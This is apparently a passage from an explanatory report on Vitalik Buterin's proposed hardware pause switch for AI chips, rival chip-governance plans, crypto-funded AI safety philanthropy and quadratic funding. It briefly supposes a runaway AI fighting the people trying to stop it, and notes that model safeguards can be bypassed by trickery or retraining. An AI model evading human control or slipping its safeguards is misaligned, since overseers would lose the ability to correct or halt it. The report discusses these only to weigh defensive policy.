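Developers would lose little until the signers withheld a signature. In December 2025 Buterin recommended such a "pause button" in reply to US Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to halt the construction of large data centres, according to Asianet News' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data* (2025). The following March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The two legislators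 want to slow AI down now, while Buterin would wait for a warning sign.

### How much time it would buy

Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, and a pause shrinks them in proportion to the world's computing power. The number of years of growth that it undoes is then

years = log(size of cut) ÷ log(4)

If the computing power used to train frontier systems grows fourfold a year, a 10-fold cut (90%) undoes about 1.7 years of growth, and a 100-fold cut (99%) about 3.3 years. These figures are illustrative, but the growth rate is realistic. Ansari reports that this computing power has doubled about every six months. Ansari also gives a total increase of 350 million times over 13 years, which is closer to 4.5-fold a year and would reduce the two estimates above to about 1.5 and 3 years.

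Researchers would keep their finished models and everything they had learned, so AI would not go back to where it was 1.7 years earlier. A government could also gather much of the remaining hardware for a single project, and its largest training run would then shrink by less than 90%.

Buterin also sees a use for the switch in a fast-moving conflict between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it. He thinks cutting the AI's computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide who wins. This would work only if the AI were running on hardware with the switch.

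He does not say how a pause would end. If factories kept making chips during it, signing again would turn on more computing power than the pause had turned off.

### Where it could fail

A pause switch in new hardware would not affect chips already sold. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If only those chips kept running, about 5% of the total, the number of running chips would fall by more than 90% but less than 99%.

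Small groups of hidden chips are hard to find. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre equivalent to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. A data centre a tenth of that size has the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if owners actively hide their chips, nobody can rule out secret sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

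Even the existing chips that investigators can find don't have Buterin's switch. Governments would have to order the owners to turn them off, and could exempt whomever they liked. This problem would shrink as hardware with the switch was added. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all the new hardware had the switch, the old chips would fall to a tenth of the total in a little over three years.

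Manufacturers would have to develop the switch first, however. Some of the parts exist, since the H100 already carries secret keys and checks that its internal software is genuine. Ansari also describes one design that scatters thousands of tiny locks across a chip and another that cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. But there is no working prototype of a hardware off-switch, and Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Buterin proposed the switch for a world in which superintelligence might be five years away, so on his timeline governments would probably have to rely on registration and inspections at first.

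Owners would also have plenty of time to tamper with hardware in their own buildings. A company trying to avoid the rules would mostly look for software flaws, which existing protections can largely handle, in Ansari's view. A well-funded criminal group might disturb a chip's voltage just as the chip checked a signature. A state could open and rewire chips, but doing this thousands of times would be far too expensive, so it would do better to plant a back door at the factory. Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect as long as breaking it costs more than obeying the rules or leaves traces inspectors can find. Buterin's target of a 90% cut could also be met even if a few owners broke their locks.

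Another weakness is that an owner could keep chips in storage, save up the weekly signatures and use them during a pause. Some designs prevent this by having each chip generate a random number and require a signature on that number, so an old signature is useless. Buterin's chips can't do this because they must all accept the same signatures, so they would need a reliable clock.

Someone would have to capture all three signers to keep the chips running through a pause, but only one to stop them. A government with influence over one body could threaten to shut down the world's AI industry, and a cyberattack on that body might shut it down by accident. If any two signatures were enough, one body couldn't cause a shutdown, but two captured bodies could prevent a pause. Buterin chose the rule that makes stopping easier. That places a surprising amount of trust in international bodies, given that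 he cites the World Health Organization's mistakes about Covid as a reason to avoid central control. Ansari gives control by several signers the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative", partly because nobody has settled who would choose the signers or what should happen if one didn't respond.

Better algorithms would also weaken the pause, and some developers would try to train models on scattered machines linked by the internet. If new methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after two years a 10-fold cut in computing power would have the effect of only a 2.5-fold cut. Algorithms should improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers with fewer chips could run fewer experiments, but people disagree about how much. In the comments on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by a group of AI forecasters, one reader expected researchers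 to find a method that could make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted limits on publishing research. Another thought about 90% of algorithmic progress depended on scale. Better algorithms would be less of a problem for Buterin's short pause than for a halt that has to last for decades.

### Other ways to control AI through chips

Many AI safety researchers also want to control AI through computing power, because only a few companies can make the necessary chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and found kill switches in four.

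The United States already uses this advantage through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Buterin objects that such controls assume "we trust our side, but not the other side". He is also wary of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the US to race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to limit its AI hardware. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally. Export controls have the advantage of already being in place, but a government can relax them for its own reasons. For example, the US has decided to let China buy the H200, a powerful AI chip. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that this helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and doesn't seem to be changing China's push to make its own chips.

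Safety researchers have proposed international limits that are closer to Buterin's. Five months after his essay, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) set out a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above a certain size by restricting the supply of chips or building controls into the hardware. According to Ansari, the proposal also includes a blockchain registry of chips.

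The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, would go further. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The original DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Smaller runs, down to 10²² operations, would need approval and monitoring, and some research would become illegal. Scher and colleagues mention Buterin's strategy of strengthening defenders early, but consider a halt the only acceptable solution.

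The AI Futures Project's scenario includes Plan A, a deal in which the US and China jointly slow AI development and move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both countries can inspect. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). This estimate is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

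| | Who can stop AI work | Whom it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pause | Any one of three international bodies | Everyone with new industrial AI hardware | For one to two years in an emergency |
| US export controls | The US government, by blocking sales | Buyers in restricted countries | Already in force |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the US and China | All countries | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly for decades |
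| Plan A | Either the US or China | AI data centres in both countries, and later elsewhere | From the signing of a deal until about 2040 |

Under both Plan A and the soft pause, one party can stop the chips without the others' consent. Plan A gives this power to the two leading AI states and leaves other countries little say, while Buterin wants international bodies to hold it. Nobody would need to inspect what a chip was computing under his proposal, but the switch would therefore stop harmless work along with dangerous work. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, whereas a soft pause would shut down a hospital's industrial AI hardware as well as a laboratory's. Letting governments exempt hospitals would also let them exempt their armies.

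Séb Krier, who works at an AI lab, objected that Plan A's power to shut down 90% of training compute gives states a tool for repression, and that states have committed far worse crimes than companies. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) says that the US president can already take control of an AI company or block its models, and that Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what was happening. One reader objected that using those existing powers is politically damaging and that the government might lose in court. Buterin's design answers part of Krier's worry, since a government couldn't use the switch to silence one company and spare another, though it could still use its influence over a signer to threaten everyone at once.

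Equal treatment would also be limited to data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that with serious effort countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A soft pause might stop an army from training a new model, but the army could still fly drones that run existing models on small chips.

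US politicians have been more willing to track chips than to install switches in them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration adopted rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and physical security, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. The proposed Chip Security Act would make companies verify that advanced chips stay in authorized places. Nvidia says it wants "No kill switches" in its products, and the bill's supporters agree. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the bill must not be interpreted as requiring one.

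## Crypto fortunes in AI safety and AI politics

Buterin became one of AI safety's largest donors in 2021, two years before he wrote about d/acc, by donating coins he hadn't asked for. By 2026 he was publicly criticizing the organization that received them. A few other people with crypto wealth have also funded AI safety work, while some of the crypto industry's biggest investors have spent heavily to elect politicians who oppose AI regulation.

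### The Shiba Inu gift

Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a token whose appeal rests on a joke, in this case about a dog breed. Its pseudonymous founder, Ryoshi, created it in August 2020 and gave half of all the coins to Buterin, according to Fortune (2021). The gift was a marketing stunt that let promoters tell buyers the inventor of Ethereum owned half the supply. The coin would do well as long as Buterin never sold, and Ryoshi defended this dependence on him by writing that "there is no greatness without vulnerability."

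Speculators then drove up the price of Shiba Inu and its imitators. At the peak in 2021, Buterin's meme coins were worth about $13 billion on paper, according to *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion*, a post on an effective altruism forum. The post credits effective altruists with encouraging him to sell the coins and give the money away, though its author had no connection to the people involved.

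Nobody could have sold the coins for $13 billion. A coin's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and the latest trade may have involved very few of them. In May 2021 Buterin gave about 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and $1.8 million in ether to CryptoRelief, a fund that the blockchain entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had started during India's second Covid wave. Shiba Inu's price then fell by 33%, cutting its market value by nearly $4 billion. Two other meme coins he donated, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, fell by 44% and 57%.

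By mid-October, CryptoRelief had collected about $430 million from all its donors, paid out $36 million, and agreed with UNICEF to buy 160 million syringes. It later returned $100 million to Buterin, who used it to start Balvi, his fund for biological defence.

Buterin destroyed most of his remaining Shiba Inu coins by sending about 410 trillion of them to an address nobody can retrieve them from. He said he didn't want that kind of power, and promised the rest to a charity with a longer-term outlook. He chose the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others to reduce large-scale risks from technology. FLI had shown him a plan to address biological, nuclear and AI risks, promote peace, and help people find the truth when others try to mislead them. Buterin assumed FLI would be able to sell only $10 million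 to $25 million worth of the coins, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires*, but by his account it raised about $500 million.

### Where the money went

FLI valued the gift at $665.8 million. It disclosed this in a European Union transparency filing in 2023 that attracted little notice, according to Politico's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024). FLI's tax returns, on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, show a loss of $123.6 million on assets sold in 2021. If nearly all of that loss was on the donated coins, FLI raised about $542 million from them, or 81% of their nominal value. That roughly matches Buterin's figure and is at least 20 times what he had expected.

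| Year | Donations to FLI | FLI's total spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | Under $0.1 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

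The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have spent nearly everything in 2022 because it transferred most of the money to other funds and nonprofits. That year its investments lost $150.8 million and it granted $372.7 million to other charities, according to accounts it filed with the German parliament's lobbying register. The largest grant on Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* page, which draws on tax data, is $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation, a related organization that Tegmark leads. Lightcone's 2022 tax return, summarized by Siviq, includes revenue of $163.3 million, so FLI must have made the transfer that year. FLI gave another $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organizations. FLI's spokesperson told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets. A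 donor-advised fund is an account at a larger charity, and outsiders usually can't tell which account paid for which grant.

Lightcone has since been returning the money to FLI, giving it $4.25 million in 2023, $21.05 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025. These payments were nearly all the donations FLI received in those three years. Adding up both organizations' tax returns therefore counts some of Buterin's gift more than once.

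The accounts are public but take some effort to piece together. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) states that FLI spent $4.4 million on its own activities and that Buterin's gift serves partly as an endowment. It omits the transfer to Lightcone, which was 37 times as large as that spending.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has spent much of its money on ordinary research. Its first Vitalik Buterin Fellows, announced in 2022, were eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher working on AI safety. FLI also recommended $1 million for the University of Cambridge's centre on existential risk, $450,000 for an AI policy programme at Berkeley and $1.1 million for a project to preserve the genetic material of threatened species. By 2025 it was granting $26.7 million a year to other charities and spending another $19.5 million itself, according to its *Finances*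 page.

### Buterin's break with FLI

On 13 March 2026 Buterin wrote a long post on X distancing himself from FLI's current work. He said FLI had moved from the broad plan it first showed him to cultural and political campaigning on AI. According to CoinDesk (2026), he had raised his concerns with FLI on "several occasions" before going public.

Buterin's general objection was that coordinated political action backed by a large pool of money can have unintended consequences. It may, he wrote, "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". His example was biological weapons. He described FLI's main approach as putting safeguards into AI models and DNA synthesizers so that they refuse dangerous requests. People can get around such safeguards by tricking a model or training it further. Buterin feared that campaigners who relied on safeguards would respond to each failure by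 demanding more control, first a ban on open-source AI and then support for one "good-guy" company that nobody else is allowed to catch up with. The rest of the world would then treat that company and its backers as an enemy.

He also repeated his complaint about exemptions for national security agencies, according to a summary published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He prefers to fund open-source technology that helps people survive, and had recently allocated about $40 million to it.

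FLI's accounts support part of his complaint. Its *Audited Financial Statements* show that spending on marketing and communications rose from $1.0 million in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024. That spending reached $5.8 million in 2025, an eighth of FLI's total, although some of its grants also pay for advocacy. Political work was not new to FLI, which had worked on AI policy since 2017 and, in August 2021, a few months after the gift, urged the European Commission to cover general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act. The work changed mostly in scale, and Buterin's money made that growth possible.

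Buterin's fear about open-source AI also had some basis. Bordelon listed limits on open-source models among the regulations FLI favoured, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told him that such limits could lock in the leading companies' advantage. But limiting some models is very different from supporting one dominant company, and FLI has never taken money from the companies that would benefit. Buterin's argument that safeguards are fragile is weaker, because a safeguard that stops most would-be attackers can work alongside the air filters and vaccines he prefers, which are also imperfect.

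Buterin doesn't reject politics altogether. His soft pause would require an international agreement, which somebody would have to campaign for. In the same post he praised FLI's research on preventing AI from concentrating power, and its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which he said "unites conservatives, progressives and libertarians, America, Europe and China". The declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is proven safe, compulsory safety tests for consumer AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. These measures are stronger than those in d/acc. He seems to object less to strict rules than to rules that one faction imposes on everybody else.

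Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, had argued for campaigning in October 2025, when FLI published an earlier statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. He said that "time is running out", since the technology might arrive within one or two years, and that he was counting on people throughout society to realize the danger and stop it. On that timeline, Buterin's defences would come too late to be the main plan. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much time is left, as it was when safety researchers criticized Buterin's first essay.

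Buterin cannot change FLI's direction. His gift was unconditional, and FLI says he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions.

### FTX

The other large crypto fortune in AI safety was Sam Bankman-Fried's, which funded the field for less than a year. He built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the declared aim of giving his profits away, a plan he took from effective altruism. In February 2022 his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund, hoping to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion that year for work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's future. By September the fund had committed about $160 million.

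FTX went bankrupt that November, when customers tried to withdraw deposits that it had secretly passed to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury later convicted him of fraud. The fund's whole staff resigned and warned grantees that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promises. One of those who resigned was Leopold Aschenbrenner. Buterin later criticized his plan for an American lead in AI.

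Some grantees had made plans around money that never arrived. Others had received their money but risked losing it, because bankruptcy law can force recipients to return payments made before a collapse. The Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group, said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of 80,000 Hours and several other effective altruist groups, agreed to pay back about $27 million. The collapse also hurt people who had never applied to FTX, because Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, paused most new commitments in its programme on long-term risks while it worked out how to spread less money over more applicants.

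FTX's investments outweighed its grants. In 2022 it put $500 million into Anthropic, a frontier lab founded by people who had left OpenAI partly over safety. In 2024 the bankruptcy's administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what FTX had paid, to help repay FTX's customers and creditors.

Bankman-Fried also supplied most of the money for Protect Our Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). The PAC spent $24 million in the 2022 Democratic primaries, officially to promote pandemic prevention. More than $10 million of this supported Carrick Flynn, an AI governance researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon and lost.

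### Other donors

Jaan Tallinn has been a steadier source of money. His first fortune came from Skype, but he also holds cryptocurrency, and in 2020 he tied his giving to the price of ether. He pledged that for each year until 2024 his grants would total at least

20,000 × the year's lowest price of one ether

In 2022, when ether fell as low as $994, his minimum was $19.9 million, and he gave about $23 million. In 2024, when the lowest price was $2,100, his minimum was $42 million, and he gave about $51 million. Using the lowest price meant that a brief surge couldn't commit him to more than he could afford. His grants still more than doubled in two years, largely because ether's price rose, which had nothing to do with how much good safety research was available.

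Tallinn's giving shouldn't all be counted as crypto money, since he also made money from Skype and invested in Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He has also changed what he funds. Bordelon quoted him saying in late 2023 that safety research "is not going to be there in time" and that he would concentrate on regulation and lobbying instead.

Jed McCaleb started Mt. Gox, an early Bitcoin exchange, and co-founded the payment networks Ripple and Stellar. In the early 2010s he gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about half a million dollars' worth of Ripple's token, XRP. He has since created two foundations that have supported AI safety, the Astera Institute and the Navigation Fund. The Navigation Fund also pays for work on farm animals and open science, and Astera has its own project to build AI modelled on the brain, so it is hard to estimate from the size of McCaleb's fortune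 how much of it goes to AI safety.

Crypto gifts have made more difference to MIRI, which is much smaller than FLI. In May 2021 MIRI announced the largest donation in its history, $15.6 million in the token of the lending system MakerDAO, from an anonymous donor. Buterin added ether worth $4.4 million. The anonymous donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million a year until 2024, with the rest available from 2025. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that continuing to develop AI would by default lead to human extinction, and it turned to public campaigning and the draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence. The 2021 gifts helped pay for this work, although MIRI was mainly a research group when it received them.

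### How much of the field's money is crypto money

By 2023 Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given somewhat more than $300 million in total to AI safety. FLI raised more than that from a single gift but has spent the money slowly. From 2023 to 2025 it spent a total of about $80 million, some of it on work on nuclear war, biodiversity and news. So crypto wealth makes up a large share of the field's savings but a smaller share of its annual spending.

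Larger totals can be misleading. In October 2026, a critic of the field published a map of AI safety funding with a headline figure of $2.9 billion, which mixes past grants, transfers between organizations and projections of future spending. Transfers alone can inflate such a figure considerably. For example, FLI's grant to Lightcone and the three years of grants back add up to about $233 million, but none of that was new money.

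### Crypto money against AI regulation

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is the clearest example of a crypto investor opposing strict rules for advanced AI. By 2024 it had joined IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch in lobbying against them, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Representative Ted Lieu had called for regulation in 2023, saying AI "freaked" him out. In 2024, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to prevent.

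The crypto industry had meanwhile found a way to influence elections. In *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, White, a researcher and prominent critic of the industry, estimates that it spent more than $130 million on the 2024 US elections, mostly through a network of super PACs called Fairshake. A few companies jointly fund the network, which supports friendly candidates in both parties and attacks unfriendly ones, usually with advertisements about other issues. In Ohio it spent $40 million to help Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and wanted stricter rules for crypto. The advertisements promised manufacturing jobs and action on illegal immigration, so voters could not tell from them that the dispute was about crypto.

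Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI regulation, uses the same method as Fairshake and some of the same people. Josh Vlasto heads Leading the Future and advises Fairshake. Chris Lehane, who helped set up Fairshake and sits on the board of the crypto exchange Coinbase, is an executive at OpenAI and one of the people behind Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz funds both networks. By late spring 2026, White had found 15 races in which crypto and AI committees were both active, with $26.5 million between them. The Republican arms of the two networks had spent in seven of the same races and backed the same candidate each time.

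People who want more regulation have started to copy this use of campaign spending. In a New York Democratic primary, a committee in the Leading the Future network spent $6.3 million against Alex Bores, who had made regulating technology a main part of his campaign. A committee funded by Anthropic spent $3.5 million to support him. White doubts that either side is acting on principle, and thinks Anthropic's support for regulation often serves to handicap its competitors.

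The two sides have very different resources. White's tracker lists contributions of $93.5 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $37.6 million from OpenAI and $20 million from Anthropic in the 2026 election cycle. FLI spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023, and as a charity it may spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying. Its spokesperson told Bordelon that its efforts "pale in comparison" to those of large technology companies. The figures aren't fully comparable, because they set campaign contributions against lobbying, and FLI can also pay for public education. White's overall total of more than $400 million is a weaker guide to spending on AI policy, because its largest contributors include Elon Musk and the investor Jeff Yass, whose political interests go well beyond AI and crypto.

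It is hard to know how many votes the money changes. Committees tend to back candidates who are already likely to win, so their win rate overstates their influence on elections. In Illinois, Juliana Stratton and La Shawn Ford won their 2026 primaries after publicly attacking the crypto industry for spending against them. But a committee can influence politicians without winning every race, if other candidates see what happened to Brown and avoid the subject.

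Vitalik Buterin has warned against choosing candidates by their stance on crypto. In an essay quoted in Fortune's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin warns against knee-jerk crypto voting* (2024), he wrote that money is only "one important sphere among several" in which people need freedom. His warning applies to AI too, since someone who votes for a candidate because of crypto may also be supporting that candidate's views on AI.

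### What the gifts do to a field's independence

Critics of AI safety often object to its billionaire funding, and Bordelon reports their worry that frightening policymakers about AI can serve the interests of the technology billionaires behind many of the groups. Crypto money partly addresses this concern for FLI, because Buterin's gift lets it refuse donations from governments, large technology companies and anyone building artificial general intelligence, and criticize all of them without risking its budget. The gift came from a dog-themed coin whose value doesn't depend on a frontier lab's success, so it gives FLI somewhat more independence from the labs than a donor with shares in Anthropic could.

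However, an organization that doesn't need to raise money also has little reason to listen to people outside it. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised $85,000 from individuals and new donors, about half a percent of what it spent, according to an earlier version of its finances page. In 2025 one donor supplied 99% of its revenue, and FLI's *Financial Statements* identify Lightcone as the source of $45.2 million. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board, and Tegmark, who leads Lightcone, chairs FLI. Supporters who dislike a campaign have little influence by withholding donations. FLI can therefore hold to an unpopular position for years, which is an advantage if the two men's judgement is good, but very little outside the organization will correct them if it is poor.

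Tallinn differs from the other donors because he is also one of FLI's five directors. The earlier version of the page said that donors, except for Tallinn, don't influence FLI's positions. The current version says he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director.

Volatile prices are easier to manage than a funder's collapse. FLI sold its coins within months and put the proceeds into an endowment, though it lost another $150.8 million on investments the following year. Tallinn tied his promises to the lowest price, and MIRI's anonymous donor limited how much MIRI could spend each year. FTX's grantees had no such protection, because the fund's promises depended on one company staying in business. A grantee can reduce that risk by finding several funders, but this helps less if they all hold cryptocurrency, because crypto prices tend to fall together.

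Donors can avoid being disappointed as Buterin was by attaching conditions, giving in instalments or choosing each project themselves. His $40 million for open-source defence gives him a much better chance of getting the work he wants, but it also makes the people doing that work more dependent on his opinion than FLI has ever been.

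## Quadratic funding and its use for AI safety work

Vitalik Buterin also helped design quadratic funding, which lets sponsors give away money without choosing the recipients themselves. Many people make small gifts to projects they like, and a formula uses those gifts to divide a larger pool of money from a sponsor. The crypto organization Gitcoin has handed out more than $60 million, mostly this way. Very little quadratic funding has gone to AI safety.

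### Why safety research lacks paying customers

Suppose a researcher finds a reliable way to tell when an AI model is lying, and publishes it. Every developer can use the method, and everyone whom a dishonest model might have harmed is safer, whether or not they helped pay for the research. Economists call this kind of work a public good. If it costs $1,000 and is worth $5 to each of a thousand people, it is worth $5,000 in total, but nobody will spend $1,000 for a $5 benefit, and each person would rather wait for somebody else to pay.

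Companies have a reason to fund some safety work themselves. For example, a company benefits from stopping its chatbot from insulting customers, and it can keep its methods secret. Published theory, independent testing and shared tools are harder to fund because they help a company's competitors as much as the company itself.

In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) compared two common ways to fund public goods, private contributions and majority voting. If people give only for their own benefit, they stop when another dollar of funding is worth just a dollar to the keenest donor, even if it would be worth hundreds of dollars to everyone combined. Majority voting usually raises more, through taxes, but it ignores how much each person cares. It can fail to fund projects that matter a lot to a small group, or whose value few people understand yet.

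### The formula

Buterin and his co-authors proposed a rule for the total that each project should receive:

total = (√gift 1 + √gift 2 + √gift 3 + …)²

The donors' gifts cover part of that total, and the sponsor pays the rest, called the match. Suppose three projects each raise $100 and the sponsor has $1,000.

| Project | Gifts | Total under the formula | Ideal match | Match from a $1,000 pool |
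|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 | $971 |
| B | 4 of $25 | $400 | $300 | $29 |
| C | 1 of $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

The square root of each gift to B is 5, the four roots add up to 20, and 20 squared is 400. Subtracting the $100 in gifts leaves an ideal match of $300. The three ideal matches total $10,200, so the sponsor reduces each one to about a tenth of its size.

The squares and roots give each donor a reason to act as if the others would follow. With full matching, an extra cent from one of A's donors brings the project about a dollar, while an extra cent from one of B's donors brings four cents and from C's donor just one. People keep giving until another cent no longer seems worth it, so each of A's donors stops when an extra dollar for the project is worth one cent to them, each of B's at 25 cents, and C's at a dollar. For every project, the last dollar of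 funding is therefore worth exactly one dollar to all its supporters combined, and spending more would cost more than it was worth to them.

This proof assumes that donors know what a project is worth to them, care only about their own benefit, and decide independently. The organizers must be able to tell one person from another. Each extra dollar must do less good than the one before, and the value of one project can't depend on another. The sponsor needs enough money to pay every match in full, and donors must not worry about where that money comes from. The proof also counts a dollar of benefit equally for rich and poor, because it assumes that society has already distributed resources fairly.

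Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. A project may be useless below a certain size, for example if it needs a full year's salary to hire a researcher. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting donors withdraw their gifts if such a project doesn't reach its target. Limited matching money is a bigger problem, and *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines how much efficiency is lost as a result. Buterin and colleagues estimate that if a sponsor can pay only a tenth of the ideal match, widely supported projects will stop growing when another dollar would still produce about $10 of benefit. That is a large shortfall, but with no match, a project with a hundred equal beneficiaries would stop growing when another dollar would still produce $100 of benefit. The shortfall is also about the same for every widely supported project, so the formula still divides the available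 money sensibly among them.

### Fake donors and cartels

C's donor can get C a much larger match through a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. If she opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each, C's donations look exactly like A's. A and C then each get about $493 from the pool, and B's match falls to $15. If she runs C herself, her $100 becomes $593.

Buterin and two colleagues calculated that fraud is profitable only above a certain number of accounts, about ten here. But their calculation leaves out most of the fraudster's own gifts, which the project also receives. With those included, two accounts are enough. If C's donor gave $50 from each of two accounts, she would get back her $100 plus a match of about $10. Buterin and his colleagues did warn that without reasonable control of fraud, the system "simply cannot get off the ground".

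Real people can also cheat together. In one of the paper's examples, 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, receive about $1 million at a tenth of the full match, and split it for $10,000 each. According to the paper, such a cartel would tend to collapse, because a member who secretly gave nothing would still collect $9,801 and keep her $1,000, leaving her $801 better off than if she had paid. But the cartel is only likely to collapse this way if members can't check on one another. Gifts on a public blockchain are visible to everyone, and a smart contract could pay only the members who had given, so the cartel would be easier to hold together in crypto than in most other places.

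Organizers have tried to prevent both kinds of cheating. The donation platform Giveth ran two parts of Gitcoin's autumn 2025 round. According to Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, donors had to reach a minimum score on Passport, a service that collects evidence that an account belongs to a distinct person. Gifts of a dollar or less were not matched. In the part for developer tools, no project could receive more than 5% of the matching pool.

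Giveth also used a formula called collusion-oriented cluster matching, which gives less weight to donors whose giving looks coordinated. A simple, extreme version would treat people who always give to the same projects as one person. The donations from C's 100 accounts would then count as a single gift of $100, and C's match would go back to zero.

These defences seem to have worked in the cases that organizers examined, though their reviews would have missed any fake donors convincing enough to fool the reviewers. Giveth found some suspicious donors who had passed the identity checks, but removing them made no practical difference once the new formula had discounted coordinated giving. The Avalanche blockchain's first quadratic round also used cluster matching. Its organizers had required identity checks, but dropped that requirement from the final calculation after a manual review found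 no Sybil attacks, according to *Announcing Round #1 Results*.

A formula that discounts coordinated giving also penalizes honest people who know one another. If A's hundred donors all belonged to the same reading group and backed the same projects, the extreme version would eliminate A's match too. Buterin and colleagues recognized that quadratic funding is meant to build communities but is safest when the donors have no strong ties. AI safety is a small field whose members read the same forums and often work together, so their gifts could look a lot like collusion.

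### Gitcoin's record

Gitcoin (2026) reports that its grants programme has distributed over $60 million to thousands of people. The Future of Life Institute spent a similar amount in 2024 and 2025 alone. Most of Gitcoin's money has gone to software for Ethereum. In the 2025 round for developer tools, 55 projects shared a pool of $200,000 and received 2,361 donations, or about 43 each.

Gitcoin has had trouble covering its costs. In December 2024 its treasury held just under $24 million, more than 97% of it in ether and less widely traded tokens, according to *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury*. The tokens included Akita, a meme coin that Buterin had donated in 2021. In May 2025 Gitcoin closed the unit that built its grants software because the unit cost more than it earned. Later that year it began asking the organizers of each field to raise money before Gitcoin added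 its own.

In early 2026, Gitcoin's strategy called for a spring round in one field, "likely d/acc", with about 70% of the money coming from outside Gitcoin. *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed replacing the large rounds with monthly campaigns, each on a different part of d/acc. The *Q1 2026 Budget Report* (MathildaDV, 2026) then announced that Gitcoin Grants would end and relaunch as the d/acc Funding Initiative.

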